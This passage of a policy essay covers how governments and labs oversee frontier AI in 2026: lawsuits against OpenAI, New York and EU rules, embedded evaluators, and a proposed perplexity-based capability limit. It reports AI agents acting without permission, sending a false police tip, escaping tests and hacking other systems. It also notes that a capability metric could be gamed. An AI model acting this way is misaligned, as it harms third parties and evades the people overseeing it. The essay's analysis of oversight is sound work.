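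No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The reply has some merit, since Anthropic's models have also acted without permission, in one case by sending a false tip to the Philadelphia police. But if the state can prove that OpenAI gave a misleading assurance, the fact that other laboratories have the same problem doesn't excuse it.

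The investigation also showed how much a state can learn about a company that does not want to disclose information. Bonta's office served a subpoena in late September. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint, which says OpenAI responded with mostly public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. A court can compel OpenAI to disclose more, but the process is slow, and OpenAI will have released many models before the case ends.

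In August, after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The change of position may be sincere, and OpenAI may also want a stricter law because such a law would bind its rivals too.

Another suit could discourage candour. On 12 November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the SpaceX companies that now develop AI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies know they can't reliably control their systems, and it draws much of its evidence from their own warnings. It cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and a statement in Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing that a catastrophe might be too large for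 the whole insurance industry to cover. A cautious lawyer who read both complaints might advise a company to promise less and warn less. Anthropic has less freedom to leave warnings out of a securities filing, though, because investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the same model, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act also requires companies to publish a framework and follow it. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and fines would rise to $3 million for repeated violations. As signed, the act was due to take effect in January 2027, so it is still untested.

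Federal law could override all three. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress displace state AI laws, without proposing any federal duty to publish a framework. SB 53 already does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, which may matter for the Pentagon agreements.

The European Union has the strongest penalties. Its AI Act imposes duties on the developers of the most powerful models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to meet them. Developers that don't sign the code still have to meet those duties. Under the code's safety and security chapter, each signatory is expected to give the EU's AI Office its full framework, and every update, within five business days. Each update must include a changelog explaining what changed and why. The regulator therefore learns of a change sooner than Californians would, but the public may see only a summary.

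Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

The Commission had not fined any AI developer under these powers by early December. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, because their agents had escaped from tests and broken into other systems. Some lawyers think the act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, Europe would have the same gap as California, with strict rules for releasing a model and weak rules for testing it beforehand.

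### Evaluators inside the companies

Most of the disputes in this history depended on facts that outsiders couldn't see, such as whether Google tested the upgraded Deep Think before releasing it. Someone on site could have answered that question within a day.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from the evaluation group METR roughly the access its own employees have. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited publishing rights.

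In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. A delay could matter as much as a redaction, because a finding published after a launch can no longer affect the decision to release the model.

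These evaluators could cut the time it takes to detect a breach to days, which would reduce what a company gains by breaking a promise before its rivals respond. They are also best placed to notice an unwritten change, such as a team that stops running a test the framework still describes. METR has shown some willingness to criticise its hosts' industry. According to Johnson, it has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test.

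METR has less power than a bank examiner. Examiners work for a government that can fine a bank or close it, and a bank can't ask them to leave. METR's main power is to publish, and it has access because Anthropic and OpenAI invited it. Either company could narrow that access later, and outsiders might miss the change. Both arrangements are less than two months old, too new to show what happens when an evaluator finds something embarrassing shortly before a launch.

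### A limit that rivals share

Laws and evaluators discourage companies from breaking promises, but they don't remove the reason companies most often give for weakening them, which is that a careless rival would get ahead. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed to address this directly by having laboratories agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise it in stages. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each stage.

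Such an agreement needs a measure that every company accepts. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model predicts a four-word passage one word at a time and gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, whose fourth root is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A model that predicts better has a lower perplexity, so a limit would presumably be a figure that no company's model could go below without approval.

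Perplexity is attractive because it is a number that anyone with the same text and access to the model's probabilities can check, unlike Anthropic's old research threshold.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that it would push laboratories toward reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. That objection is the most serious, because reinforcement learning can make a model better at hacking without making it much better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

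By 5 December the two companies had exchanged a proposal and some figures, but neither had made a binding commitment. Any agreement would also need somebody to verify each company's numbers for the others. METR already has people inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but not inside Google, Meta or xAI, any of which could be the careless rival the agreement is meant to rule out.
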